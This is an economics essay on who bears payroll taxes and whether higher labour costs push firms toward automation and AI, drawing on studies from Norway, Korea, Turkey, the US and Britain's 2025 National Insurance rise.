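Many states ran out of money for unemployment benefits after the 2008 recession, and some raised the payroll taxes that fund those benefits in 2010 and 2011. Guo compared nine states that raised the taxes with eight that changed them little, looking at firms with many past layoffs because they were probably paying close to the maximum. The maximum tax rose by an average of $378 per worker. For each extra $100, a firm's employment growth over the year fell by 0.43 percentage points, while earnings hardly changed.

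For a worker paid $30,000, $100 is a third of 1% of pay, so this is a large response. The firms had recently laid off many people and were recovering from a deep recession, so they may have been unusually sensitive. Guo could not see firms' tax rates and inferred them from past job losses.

Firms adjusted by hiring less rather than by firing. The tax applies only to the first part of each worker's annual pay, often around $10,000 at the time, so an employer has usually paid all of it by spring and saves no tax by dismissing someone in June, but owes the tax again for each new hire. Young and low-paid workers lost the most. Guo also cites a 2021 study by Johnston of yearly changes in individual firms' rates, which likewise found little effect on earnings and a large one on hiring.

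### Why the results differ

Estimates differ partly because workers benefit from some payroll taxes more than others. Kugler and Kugler note that earlier US studies by Gruber and a co-author found full pass-through to wages for disability insurance and maternity cover, which workers can expect to use. In Colombia, all employers paid for family allowances that only low-income households received, and for training programmes that some firms never used. When an American firm's unemployment tax rises because of last year's layoffs, its current staff get nothing in return, so they have no reason to accept less pay.

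Employers can't pass a payroll tax on to minimum-wage workers by lowering their pay. If the legal minimum is $15 an hour, a 7.65% tax raises the cost of a minimum-wage worker to $16.15 an hour. In Colombia's expansion years, a 10-point tax rise lowered pay by 1.4% for production workers and 2.9% for other staff, who were less likely to be near the minimum wage. A flat payroll tax therefore probably raises labor costs by a larger percentage for low-paid workers than for others.

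Employers' power to set wages can raise or lower the share of a payroll tax change that reaches workers' pay. A firm with this power may give its staff little of a tax cut, as in Brazil, or share it with them, as in Sweden. Guo cites Biró and colleagues, who found that less productive firms used a tax cut to employ more people, while more productive firms used it to raise pay.

Firms also need time to pass a payroll tax on to workers. Employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, so they have to offset a tax increase with smaller raises. If pay normally grows by 3% a year, offsetting 7.65% takes about two and a half years with no raises. Unemployment tax rates can change every year, before wages have adjusted to the last change. The state of the economy also matters. According to Guo, a payroll tax cut in Finland had little effect on employment until the 2008 recession, when it helped firms get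 through it. But time alone isn't enough for wages to adjust, since Swedish pay still showed no jump at the age limit after six years.

### A tax on one firm and a tax on all of them

Almost every US employer owes the 7.65% employer share of payroll tax. By contrast, most studies that find low pass-through to wages compare people or firms that owe more tax with others in the same labour market that owe less.

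If one firm alone owed an extra 7.65% payroll tax, it would have to cut pay by 7.1% to offset it, while its workers could still earn the old wage at a competitor. Pacheco, in a thesis on Brazilian employers' power over wages, estimates that a firm that raises pay by 1% attracts 4.4% more workers, but that a labour market in which every firm does so attracts only 1.4% more. Based on the 4.4% estimate, the firm would lose more than a quarter of its workforce if it cut pay by 7.1%.

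If every employer owes the tax, all of them have the same reason to hold pay down, and a worker who quits will find the same lower wage elsewhere. Workers can respond only by working less, stopping work or working off the books. If *ε* is 0.7 for a whole country, a 7.1% pay cut reduces work by about 5%.

The pass-through formula shows how much this matters. The table assumes that firms cut employment by 1% when labour costs rise by 1%, whoever owes the tax. It combines Brazilian estimates with the 0.7 from the US model, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its size.

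| Who owes the 7.65% tax | *ε* | Pass-through | Rise in labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 4.4 | 19% | 6.2% |
| Every firm in a local market | 1.4 | 42% | 4.5% |
| Every firm in the country | 0.7 | 59% | 3.2% |
| Every firm in the country, with benefits that workers value at half their cost | 0.7 | 79% | 1.6% |

Older US data fit this pattern. According to Guo, Anderson and Meyer (1997, 2000) separated the part of the unemployment tax that all firms in an industry share from the part that depends on a firm's own record. They found that firms passed the industry part on to workers but not the part based on their own record.

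Difference-in-differences can also miss wage changes that reach both groups. It subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the taxed group, so if a tax lowers pay equally in both, it shows no effect on wages. In Sweden, the comparison by age did not show raises for older colleagues, and Saez and colleagues write that the tax "might then still fall largely on (average) net wages" across the whole economy. The same problem affects Norway, where *Taxing Labor* (Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner, 2026) reports that wages moved alike at firms facing larger and smaller tax rises. It also affects Colombia to some extent, because the tax rise was national and the calculations remove any change common to all plants in the same year, which leaves mostly small differences between plants.

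Estimates of employment effects can be too large for a similar reason. For each 1% saved on payroll, the Swedish firms with many young workers added nearly 2% to their workforce, while employment among all young Swedes rose by only 0.2%. Some of the firms' growth probably came from taking business from competitors, as Saez and colleagues acknowledge. A national tax cut could not help every firm do this at once, so a study of how much equipment taxed firms buy may overstate the effect of a uniform tax on technology.

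A more general argument supports full pass-through to wages in the long run. Suppose a product sells for $60 and takes an hour of work and $20 of machine time, the least that investors will accept for the machine. A firm can then pay at most $40 for the hour. If a payroll tax raises the cost of the hour to $43.06, the firm loses money on every unit, and firms shrink or close until the wage falls to $37.16 and the hour costs $40 again, including the tax. The worker then bears the whole tax, and the firm has no more reason to automate than before.

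This depends on investors insisting on the same return. If they accept less because fewer people are working and machines have less to do, machine time becomes cheaper, firms can afford to pay more than $40 an hour for labour, and part of the tax stays in the cost of labour. This happens in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. How savers respond to a lower return therefore determines both whether capital is undertaxed in their model and how much a labour tax can steer firms in the long run.

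The national evidence doesn't settle who bears the tax. Chile's nationwide cut supports full pass-through to wages, though Gruber also relied on tax rates that differed between firms. Kugler and Kugler cite Heckman and Pagés's comparison of Latin American countries, which found that wages absorb only about a third of social security contributions. Those taxes were national, but minimum wages bind widely in the region and many people can leave for untaxed work, so wages may absorb a larger share in the US. Guo repeats Hamermesh's older remark that employers would not fight payroll tax increases so hard if they could shift the whole burden to workers. They might still fight if the shift took several years, because they would pay the tax in the meantime.

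How much a payroll tax encourages firms to replace workers with AI depends partly on whether the tax is long-standing or has recently changed. The US employer's rate has been 7.65% since 1990, so wages have had decades to adjust. It seems reasonable to assume that workers bear between half and all of the tax through lower wages, which puts the extra cost of labour to firms between zero and 3.8%. The lower estimates of workers' share from Sweden, Brazil and the American states are a better guide to the first years after a change, including a nationwide one like Britain's in 2025. Abolishing the US tax could likewise make workers cheaper for a few years, until employers had bid wages up.

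AI may raise pass-through by making workers easier to replace, which increases *η*. At an *η* of 3, the national figure in the table rises from 59% to 81%. People whose tasks AI can do would then keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. Employers cannot cut pay below the minimum wage, so if a minimum-wage worker is too expensive after tax, the employer must either keep paying or replace them.

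## Whether firms automate when labour costs more or machines cost less

Most payroll tax studies record only jobs and wages, so they can't show whether firms bought machines to do the work. Ku and colleagues matched Norwegian employment records with customs data on the machines each firm imported, which provides the most direct evidence on whether a payroll tax leads firms to automate.

### A tax rise that came from outside

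Norwegian employers pay payroll tax at a rate that depends on where each employee lives. The government introduced lower rates for remote areas in the 1970s to stop people moving away. By 2003 the rate ranged from 14.1% in the central regions to zero in the far north. In 1999, a court that applies European single-market rules to Norway found that the lower rates broke those rules, and Norway eventually agreed to phase them out except in the far north, where the rate stayed at zero. In 2004, one zone's rate jumped from 10.6% to 14.1%, while two others, at 5.1% and 6.4%, began rising in steps that would have reached 14.1% by 2007.

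Norwegian firms expected the change to be permanent. But in July 2006 the European authority that had demanded it accepted the old system under new regional aid guidelines, and the rates returned to their 2003 levels in January 2007. Regulators outside Norway caused both the rise and the reversal for reasons unrelated to business conditions in the regions, so it is easier to attribute what firms did next to the tax.

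A subsidy refunded the extra tax up to about $38,000 a year per firm. It protected small firms almost completely, so Ku and colleagues left out firms with a yearly wage bill below about $424,000. Larger firms used up the subsidy and paid the higher rate on each additional worker.

For each of the remaining 11,868 firms, the study used where its 2003 staff lived to calculate how much its average tax rate was due to rise by 2007. If half of a firm's wage bill went to people in a 14.1% zone and half to people in the 6.4% zone, its rate was due to rise by 3.85 points. Neighbouring firms could face different rises because their workers lived in different places. In 2,016 firms the rate was due to rise by at least 3 points, and by 6.1 on average. In the other 9,852 the average was 0.3 points. The study used a difference-in-differences design to compare these two groups, whose average planned rises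 differed by 5.8 points and which had followed similar trends before 2004.

### Fewer hires and some more machines

If workers had borne the whole tax, pay at the more heavily taxed firms would have fallen by about 5.8% relative to the others. Among workers Ku and colleagues could follow over time, it fell by 1% at most, too little to distinguish from no change. The firms' labour costs therefore rose by nearly the full tax, and they cut employment by 6%, or about 1% for each 1% rise in the cost of labour. That is about twice the average response in a review of earlier studies, which found a labour demand elasticity of −0.55.

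The firms did this without extra layoffs. About 60% of the fall happened inside existing workplaces, all of it through less hiring, and most of the rest came from firms opening fewer new workplaces. People who worked at the taxed firms in 2003 were as likely to have a job in the following years as people at the other firms.

In 2003, 23% of the taxed firms imported automation goods, such as robots, conveyors and computer-controlled machine tools. That share then rose by 2.1 points relative to the other firms, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 3.7 points. The share that imported anything barely changed, so a general increase in importing does not explain the rise.

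Ku and colleagues also looked at research spending and at surveys in which firms describe their innovations. Fewer of the taxed firms did any research, but those that did spent about 23% more. The share of firms reporting innovations that reduced labour costs rose by 7.3 percentage points from 19%, though the margin of error just includes zero. Firms did not launch more new products.

The results differed by firm size. Ku and colleagues divided the firms at the median wage bill, about $750,000 a year, so many of their "large" firms would count as small businesses elsewhere.

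| Effect of the tax rise | All firms | Large firms | Medium-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −6.0% | −6.8% | −4.6% |
| Share importing automation goods | +2.1 points | +3.6 points | no clear change |
| Research spending | +21% | +27% | −63% |
| Value added per worker | +6.2% | +7.0% | +3.2% |
| Total factor productivity | +0.4% | +0.5% | no clear change |
| Labour share | −5.0% | −6.9% | −2.5% |

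Only large firms automated. Redesigning a production line costs about the same whether it replaces two workers or twenty, so it pays off sooner in a bigger firm. The tax also left every firm with less cash, and research is one of the easier things to cut. Medium-sized firms seem to have cut it, while larger ones invested in automation to offset the tax.

### How much of the change was automation

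The rise in machine imports is too small to explain the jobs that disappeared. Ku and colleagues weight each firm by the size of its 2003 workforce, so the 2.1-point rise represents firms with about 2% of the workers. Even if those firms had cut every job, total employment would have fallen by about 2%, not 6%.

Total factor productivity rose by only 0.4%, which Ku and colleagues interpret as a modest gain for the jobs lost, as so-so automation would produce. But 0.4% is an average over all the taxed firms. If the whole gain had come from the firms that newly imported machines, each would have become about 19% more productive, which is too large a gain for so-so automation. More likely, many other firms changed how they worked in ways the import records do not show.

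Those records show whether a firm imported automation goods in a given year but not how much it bought, and they leave out machines made in Norway. They cover equipment for factory-floor jobs but not software. The most commonly imported items were regulating instruments and industrial tools rather than robots. Ku and colleagues also added some goods, such as industrial furnaces and metal presses, that do not directly replace workers but that firms often buy along with automated machinery.

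Medium-sized firms did not automate but still cut employment by 4.6%. If large firms would have cut about as much without new machines, automation accounts for roughly 2 percentage points of their 6.8% cut, though the difference between the two groups' cuts is within the margin of error.

Ku and colleagues infer from theory that firms changed their technology as well as the balance between workers and equipment. If firms had changed only that balance, the ratio of equipment to workers would have had to rise by about 1% for each 1% rise in the relative cost of labour to explain the observed rise in value added per worker. Two reviews of the evidence put the figure between 0.3% and 0.87%. In the task model that Ku and colleagues borrow from Acemoglu and Restrepo, firms also hand whole tasks to machines, which accounts for the rest of the rise. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on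 the model and on estimates with wide margins of error.

Investment per worker rose by 14%, but total investment rose by only 7%, which is not clearly different from zero. The rest of the per-worker increase comes from firms having fewer workers.

There are two more reasons to doubt the size of the response. Norway had introduced a tax credit in 2002 that refunded 20% of approved research costs. Both groups of firms could claim it, so it should not have created the difference between them, but it made research cheaper just as workers became more expensive, and the response might have been weaker without it. Also, when Ku and colleagues used each firm's exact tax rise instead of comparing the two groups, the estimated effect on machine imports was about 0.2 points per point of tax and no longer statistically significant. The effects on employment, research and productivity persisted.

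The Norwegian study supports the claim that a payroll tax leads firms to produce the same amount with fewer people. Its evidence that firms replaced people with machines is weaker. It also can't show whether the tax moved firms from assistance to replacement, because none of the data measure assistance. Some of the imported tools and new methods may have helped the remaining workers do more.

### After the tax fell again

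Norway's payroll tax rates returned to their old levels in 2007, but from 2007 to 2010 employment at the taxed firms was still 5.8% lower, relative to the other firms, than before the reform. Investment per worker and productivity at the taxed firms also stayed higher.

Machine purchases can explain why a temporary tax would have a lasting effect. Suppose a worker costs $40,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $155,000, lasts five years and costs $10,000 a year to run. Ignoring interest, the machine costs $41,000 a year, so the firm keeps the worker. A payroll tax rise of 5.8 points increases the worker's cost to $42,320, so the firm buys the machine. When the tax goes away, the worker costs $40,000 again, but the firm has already paid for the machine and can keep running it for $10,000 a year.

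With these numbers, the effect lasts only as long as the machine, and the firm would hire again after five years. The Norwegian data end in 2010, when equipment bought during the reform was only four to six years old, so they can't show whether the jobs came back later. A firm that has redesigned its whole process around the machine might never go back to using workers.

However, employment can stay low after a payroll tax ends for reasons unrelated to machines. Medium-sized firms did not automate, yet their average employment from 2004 to 2010 was also lower. In Sweden, the employment gains from the payroll tax cut for young workers continued after they were no longer eligible, and new equipment does not explain this. A firm that gets used to a smaller staff, or that decided in 2005 not to open a second workshop, may not reconsider just because the tax has changed. The estimate for machine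 imports averages the years with the tax and the years after it, so it provides little evidence about why employment stayed low.

Firms kept operating with fewer workers after the payroll tax returned to its old rate, which also explains most of the fall in the labour share. Ku and colleagues count the tax as part of what goes to labour. If the tax had been at its planned level, each worker would have cost 5.8% more and added 6.2% more value, so labour's share would hardly have changed. Workers' pay would still have shrunk as a share of value added, but the government would have collected most of the difference. The measured fall of 5% covers 2004 to 2010, and the tax was back at its old rate for four of those seven years.

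If a payroll tax rise led a firm to buy a machine, cutting the tax afterwards may not make the firm give it up, which is discouraging for a government that wants to slow automation. The effect should be weaker for AI that a firm rents by the month, because the firm has spent less upfront.

### Finland and the change in who gets hired

Payroll tax rates also vary between firms in Finland. Benzarti and Harju (2021), in *Using Payroll Tax Variation to Unpack the Black Box of Firm-Level Production*, found that firms facing higher rates employed far fewer people and that workers' earnings did not change, the same combination as in Norway. These firms moved away from low-skilled, routine and manual workers and towards more productive ones.

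In the working-paper version, Benzarti and Harju reported that firms paying higher taxes also reduced their investment. This is evidence against automation, because a firm that had replaced its routine workers with machines would normally have invested more, at least for a while. The summary of the published version omits the investment result and reports slightly lower output instead. The change in staff does look like automation, since routine and manual jobs are the easiest for industrial machines to take over.

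The Finnish firms may have shrunk and kept their best people, as Norway's medium-sized firms seem to have done. Or the more productive staff may have taken over the routine work, perhaps with software they already had, which would be closer to assistance than replacement. Either way, the workers who lost out were the ones whose tasks were easiest to get done without them. A uniform payroll tax can therefore reduce demand for low-skilled work even when firms buy no new machines.

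### Minimum wages and robots

A minimum wage rise is a useful comparison because employers can't offset it by cutting the same workers' pay. But it raises the cost of only low-paid workers, while a payroll tax also raises the cost of employing the engineers who install and maintain machines.

*Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses US Census records on factories and their robot imports from 1992 to 2021. Its preferred method compares similar firms on opposite sides of a state border, where the economy is much the same but the minimum wage differs. A 10% rise in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% of its average level, so if 5% of factories had robots, the share would rise to 5.4%.

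For comparison, the Norwegian tax raised the cost of every worker at a firm by 5.8% and increased the share of firms importing automation goods by about 9% of its starting level. The American response may be stronger than it looks. If minimum-wage workers received a tenth of a factory's payroll, a 10% rise in the minimum wage would add only 1% to its labour costs. One explanation is that the rise applied to the very workers whose jobs robots could do. If so, the effect of a payroll tax on automation depends less on its average size than on how much of it falls on low-paid workers doing tasks that machines can handle.

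Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016. Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun (2024), in *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey*, compared manufacturers by the share of their staff who earned the minimum wage in 2015. They found no significant effect on robot imports overall. When they separated firms by size, however, the chance of importing robots rose for each extra percentage point of staff on the minimum wage, by 0.4% at firms with 50 to 249 employees and by 2% or more at larger ones.

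Very few Turkish firms were able to react. Out of more than 465,000 manufacturers, 716 had ever imported a robot, and 258 of those were among the 2,006 largest. Minimum-wage workers made up less than 5% of staff at the firms with robots, compared with more than 40% of the whole workforce that Akgunduz and colleagues studied. The firms hit hardest were therefore mostly too small to automate. With so few robot buyers, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The effect was stronger at larger firms with more workers in routine jobs, and in industries with more competition.

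Akgunduz and colleagues cite two other studies, of Germany and China, that also found minimum wage rises made firms more likely to adopt robots. Together with the Norwegian findings, this is fairly consistent evidence that more expensive labour leads some firms to automate. Only the larger firms respond, and the number of firms automating changes little relative to the change in labour costs.

### When higher wages change what inventors build

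These studies may understate the effect because they compare firms that can all buy the same machines. If a wage rise leads a machine maker to invent a better packing robot, firms unaffected by the rise can buy it too, so comparing them with affected firms will not show the full effect.

*Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) used firms' patents and found, according to Ku and colleagues, that minimum wage rises affecting a machine maker's customers led it to develop more automation technology. Acemoglu and colleagues had argued that taxes influence which tools developers build, but had not measured this link between labour costs and innovation.

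The patent study is about wages rather than taxes. A payroll tax would have the same effect only where it raises labour costs for the firms that buy the machines. The study also implies that a tax in one country matters less to inventors than labour costs across all their markets. A payroll tax cut in a small country would therefore have little effect on what a global supplier develops, but a change in the US might have more.

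### South Korea makes robots more expensive

South Korea, which has some of the densest use of industrial robots in the world, has lowered the cost of machines since 2002 by giving firms a tax credit for buying automation equipment. Firms subtract the credit from their tax bill and still claim ordinary depreciation. Until 2017 it was worth 7% of the purchase price for small firms, 5% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. In 2018 a new government that wanted to make taxes fairer cut the credit to 3% for medium-sized firms and 1% for large ones, a change newspapers called a robot tax. The rate for small firms stayed at 7%.

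*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) compares firms and industries before and after the cut. In the version in Braun's *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026), new robot installations fell by about 30% relative to the same industries in Japan. Within South Korea, industries with a larger share of affected firms also cut back more.

The tax change was small. Braun gives the example of a medium-sized firm that spends $100,000 on a robot. At a 24% tax rate, the firm's tax savings, including those from depreciation, were worth about $24,459 before the reform and $22,459 after it. The robot's after-tax cost therefore rose from $75,541 to $77,541, or 2.6%. A 30% fall in purchases would mean that firms bought more than 11% fewer robots for each 1% rise in after-tax cost.

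That looks too strong to be the effect of price alone. The same government reduced research credits for large firms and raised several other taxes, and firms may have expected more to come. Japan's robot installations also vary a lot from year to year, which makes the comparison with Japan noisy.

Other studies find large investment responses, though. Braun cites Eric Zwick and James Mahon's (2017) estimate that raising US bonus depreciation by 20 percentage points increased investment in eligible equipment by 10% to 17%. Doubling that gives an increase of 20% to 34% for a 40% bonus. In Braun's example, a 40% bonus is worth about $1,800 on a $100,000 machine, slightly less than the $2,000 that the Korean firm lost.

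These responses are so large partly because some firms are short of cash. Zwick and Mahon found that those firms responded 1.5 to 2.6 times as strongly as others. In South Korea, too, the fall in total investment came entirely from younger and smaller firms, which usually find it harder to borrow. They cut yearly investment by around 5% of their assets. Older and larger firms did not reduce total investment and seem to have bought other things instead of robots.

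Employment at those older and larger firms rose by about 4% relative to similar firms that kept the full credit, while their wage bill hardly changed, so the new workers were probably low-paid. Kang, Lee and Quach studied the same reform using revenue thresholds. According to Braun, they found that employment rose by 3.8% at firms with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million), while earnings per worker fell. Both results fit the idea that the credit had paid firms to replace people in modestly paid jobs.

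The employment result is fragile, however. Holtmann and colleagues wrote in their 2025 summary that affected firms as a whole increased employment. In Braun's later version, the average effect is 2% and not clearly different from zero. The rise is statistically significant only at firms with easier access to money, and it is not clearly larger at those firms than at the others. The data also don't show how many robots each firm bought, so nobody can check whether the firms that hired were the ones that had given up robots.

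Braun also reports that sales at the firms with easier access to money rose by nearly 6% and operating profit by about 17%, and concludes that the credit had led them to buy too many robots. This is partly believable, because operating profit leaves out tax credits, so a firm may accept slightly lower profits to collect them. But a credit worth 2% more of a robot's price could hardly have held profits down by so much, and those firms had always been free to buy fewer robots, so something else probably helped them after 2018.

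### Cheaper equipment in the United States

US bonus depreciation lowers the price of equipment in general. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett, Ohrn and colleagues (2021) compared US factories that gained more from it with factories that gained less. The factories that gained more invested more and employed more people, but their wages and productivity did not rise. On balance, cheaper machines did not lead these factories to replace their workers, which seems to conflict with both the Norwegian and the Korean results.

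The conflict disappears once one separates two effects. When machines get cheaper, a firm uses more machines and fewer workers for each unit it produces. But its costs also fall, so it can lower its prices and sell more, and producing more takes more workers. Write *k* for the share of the firm's costs that goes on machines, *σ* for how strongly the firm swaps workers for machines when their relative cost changes by 1%, and *D* for the percentage by which its sales rise when its price falls by 1%. If the firm passes on its costs, standard theory gives:

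change in employment when machines cost 1% less = *k* × (*D* − *σ*)

change in employment when labour costs 1% more = −(1 − *k*) × *D* − *k* × *σ*

The two effects work in opposite directions in the first formula, and employment rises if customers respond more strongly than the firm substitutes. They work in the same direction in the second, because more expensive labour makes the firm both replace workers with machines and sell less. The table shows the effect on employment when machines account for 30% of costs.

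| Type of firm | *D* | *σ* | Machines 5% cheaper | Labour 5% more expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales respond strongly, machines work alongside people | 2 | 0.6 | +2.1% | −7.9% |
| Sales barely respond, machines work alongside people | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.5% | −2.0% |
| Sales respond strongly, machines do people's jobs | 2 | 3 | −1.5% | −11.5% |

The American factories seem to fit the first row, because bonus depreciation covers nearly all equipment, including forklifts, vans and hand-held scanners that need a worker. The Korean credit fits the third row better, because it covered a narrow list of automation equipment. In both rows, employment falls when labour becomes more expensive, as it did in Norway, so the Norwegian and American findings can both be right.

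A Finnish subsidy for new technology also helped firms grow. Hirvonen and colleagues (2022), as Braun describes their work, found that firms used the money to make new kinds of products rather than to replace workers making the old ones. Sales at the Norwegian firms hardly changed, though they might have risen if those firms had been able to do the same, and the margin of error includes a fall of about 6%. Lost customers may therefore explain some of the lost jobs, but probably not all, since value added per worker rose.

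A firm can also grow by taking customers from other firms. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages* lists studies from France, the Netherlands, Spain and Denmark in which firms that automated also expanded. As with Sweden's payroll tax cut, firms can't all win customers from each other at once, so *D* is much smaller for a whole economy than for one firm. The national effect is therefore closer to the second row. The American comparison of factories probably overstates the jobs that bonus depreciation creates, and the Norwegian comparison probably overstates the jobs that a nationwide payroll tax destroys.

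This affects which tax a government should change if it wants firms to automate less. A payroll tax cut and a tax on machines can change the cost of labour relative to machines equally, but the cut lowers a firm's total costs and lets it grow, while the tax on machines raises them. In South Korea, firms that were short of cash bought much less equipment after the credit shrank, and there is no clear evidence that they hired more workers to make up for it.

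## Evidence from the AI years: Britain's 2025 tax rise and how firms use AI

Britain raised its payroll tax just as its firms were starting to use AI, so it comes closest to a real-world test of whether such taxes affect how firms use AI. British employers pay National Insurance contributions on each worker's pay above a yearly threshold, with no upper cap like the American one. In April 2025 the rate rose from 13.8% to 15% and the threshold fell from £9,100 to £5,000, according to the Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025). The government also raised the Employment Allowance, which eligible employers can subtract from their yearly bill, from £5,000 to £10,500.

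### Which workers became more expensive

For anyone earning more than £9,100 a year, the new rules add £505.80 plus 1.2% of pay to the employer's bill.

| Yearly pay | Tax before | Tax after | Rise | Rise as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | £814 | £1,500 | £686 | 4.6% |
| £39,039 | £4,132 | £5,106 | £974 | 2.5% |
| £100,000 | £12,544 | £14,250 | £1,706 | 1.7% |

The middle row is median full-time pay, according to CareerMetrics' *Employer NI Hike One Year On*. The rise is proportionally largest for low-paid workers, as the IFS's *Proportional increase in employer cost by employee earnings, 2025–26* (2024) also found. Business owners complained more about the lower threshold than the higher rate, according to City AM's *Business owners still plan staff cuts due to last year's NICs raid*. Their complaint fits the figures, since the lower threshold costs £615 per worker at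 the new rate, and the higher rate costs more than that only for people earning over about £60,000.

The lower threshold works like a fee per employee. A firm that cuts the job of a worker earning £25,000 a year now saves £3,000 in tax, £806 more than before. If it halves the worker's hours instead, it saves £1,875, only £150 more than before. The reform therefore did much more to reward using AI to cut jobs than using it to shorten everyone's week.

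AI has spread fastest in a different part of the labour market. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, summarised in American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found that 54% of information firms in American payment records were paying regularly for AI by December 2025, against 12% of hotels and restaurants. If British hotels and restaurants are similar, the tax rose most where firms had the least use for AI.

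The pattern of job losses across industries fits exposure to the tax rise more closely than exposure to AI. In October 2026 British employers had 95,000 fewer people on their payrolls than a year earlier, according to the national statistics office (ONS, 2026). Wholesalers and retailers lost 79,000, while administrative and support services gained 52,000. But shops also employ office staff whose work AI can do, and many shops have been losing trade to online sellers for years.

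### What firms expected to do, and what they did

The Bank of England and two universities run the Decision Maker Panel, a monthly survey of British finance chiefs. Between November 2024 and January 2025 they asked 2,299 firms how they expected to respond to the tax rise (Yotzov, Bloom and colleagues, 2025, *The expected impact of changes in National Insurance Contributions on UK firms*). Between August and October 2025 they asked what firms had actually done. Firms could choose more than one answer.

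| Response to the tax rise | Expected | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lower profit margins | 62% | 64% |
| Higher prices | 56% | 37% |
| Fewer employees | 53% | 44% |
| Lower wages | 38% | 17% |
| Other | 9% | 12% |

Few firms lowered wages, which suggests that most of the tax initially added to labour costs. Britain's official forecasters assumed that firms would pass 61% of the tax on to workers through lower wages from 2026–27, according to slides from the IFS.

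Firms that said they had cut staff because of the tax shrank by 4.5% in the year to November 2025, while the others grew by 2.1%. The gap between them was 6.6 percentage points, up from 2.9 a year earlier. The Bank of England takes the widening as a sign that the tax is an important reason for weaker employment. This evidence is suggestive, but the grouping relies on firms' own explanations, and a firm that was shrinking anyway could easily have blamed the tax.

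The panel didn't offer automation as an answer. A firm that replaced a clerk with AI would have ticked "fewer employees" and perhaps "other", so the answers can't show whether software took over the work or it was left undone.

Other surveys did ask about automation. The accountancy firm S&W surveyed 500 business owners a couple of months after the tax rise. Six in ten were using more technology and automation to replace people, and one in three planned further job cuts (City AM, *Further job cuts needed to cope with tax raid, businesses warn*). In a British Standards Institution survey, 41% of businesses said AI was letting them cut headcount, and nearly a third now considered AI before hiring a person (City AM, *Sunak urges rethink on taxing jobs as AI begins to reshape hiring*). In October 2026 the consultancy Deloitte found that 52% of British finance chiefs expected AI to cut headcount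 (The Straits Times, *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms*, 2026).

These figures are weak evidence about the tax. Firms everywhere are buying more AI, and the published results don't show how many would have done so without a tax rise. Owners who dislike a tax also have a reason to exaggerate its effects. Tax Policy Associates' *Universities UK* (2026), from a tax think tank, notes that people agree to pay for something in surveys two to three times as often as they do in practice, and that employers predicted job cuts before each rise in the minimum wage that didn't follow. The Decision Maker Panel has the same problem, since fewer than half as many firms lowered wages as had expected to.

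### Why the tax is hard to isolate

The minimum wage for workers aged 21 and over rose by 6.7% in the same month, to £12.21 an hour. A minimum-wage employee working 37.5 hours a week cost the employer about £24,130 a year before April 2025 and £26,630 afterwards, a rise of 10.4%. About two-thirds of that rise came from the higher wage and one-third from the National Insurance changes. In an analysis by the Low Pay Commission (2025), which advises the government on the minimum wage, firms with more minimum-wage staff reported slower employment growth, though the estimates were uncertain.

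Demand for workers was already weak. The Institute for Employment Studies' *The unintended consequences of good intentions* reports that the official vacancy figures, which cover overlapping three-month periods, had fallen 34 times in a row, a decline of almost three years. The CBI, which lobbies for business, also blames squeezed profits and the Employment Rights Act, which it says makes hiring riskier.

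AI improved throughout the period. The US provides a partial check on the effect of that improvement, because AI spread there too but the employer payroll tax rate has not changed since 1990. Kharazian and colleagues cite American payroll records showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 16% after the release of ChatGPT in the occupations most exposed to AI. A similar fall in Britain would therefore not be evidence that the tax caused it.

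The tax rise was also small, making a median full-time worker about 2.3% more expensive to employ. In Norway, a 5.8% rise in labour costs raised the share of firms importing automation goods by 2.1 points, so a proportional response in Britain would be about 0.8 points. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a study based on a US Census Bureau survey, projected that the share of American firms using AI would grow from 18% to 22% in six months. A tax effect of under a point would be very hard to detect against that trend.

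No published study seems to have examined whether the 2025 rise led firms to automate. In May 2026 a member of parliament asked what assessment the government had made of how higher employment costs affect firms' decisions to replace workers with AI. The Department for Business and Trade's June reply, *Artificial Intelligence and Automation* (2026), cites no such assessment.

### Two groups the tax rise spared

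A difference-in-differences study could use Britain's exemption for young workers. Employers owe no National Insurance on pay up to £50,270 for employees under 21 and apprentices under 25, according to HM Treasury's *Employers' Contributions* (2026). When a worker on £15,000 turns 21, the employer's yearly National Insurance bill rises from zero to £1,500, compared with £814 before April 2025.

If the tax encourages replacement, jobs for 21- and 22-year-olds should have declined relative to jobs for 20-year-olds after April 2025. The relative decline should have been larger in work that AI can do, such as answering customers' emails, than in work it can't, such as cleaning. The minimum wage complicates the comparison because it rose by more for younger workers. Employers could also respond to the tax by hiring 20-year-olds instead of 21-year-olds, without using AI.

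Employers may not react much to the exemption. Tax Policy Associates describe a 2018 evaluation for the tax authority, HMRC, which surveyed 907 employers that claimed the reliefs for young workers and apprentices. Of these, 80% absorbed the saving. Among those that had taken on more under-21s, only 2% mentioned the relief as a reason.

The Employment Allowance offers a sharper comparison, because the reform reduced the tax saving from replacing a worker at some firms and increased it at others. Suppose one firm has three workers on £25,000 each and another has six. The new allowance covers the smaller firm's entire £9,000 bill, so it saves no tax by replacing a worker, whereas under the old rules it would have saved £1,583. The larger firm still pays after using up its allowance, so its saving from replacing a worker rose by more than a third, from £2,194 to £3,000. Researchers could check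 whether firms like the larger one then bought more AI or hired fewer people.

But the Norwegian and Turkish evidence suggests that firms this small seldom automate, and they employ few people. The Resolution Foundation (2025), a think tank, estimates that the bigger allowance fully offsets the tax rise for the employers of only 8% of low-paid workers.

### The British debate

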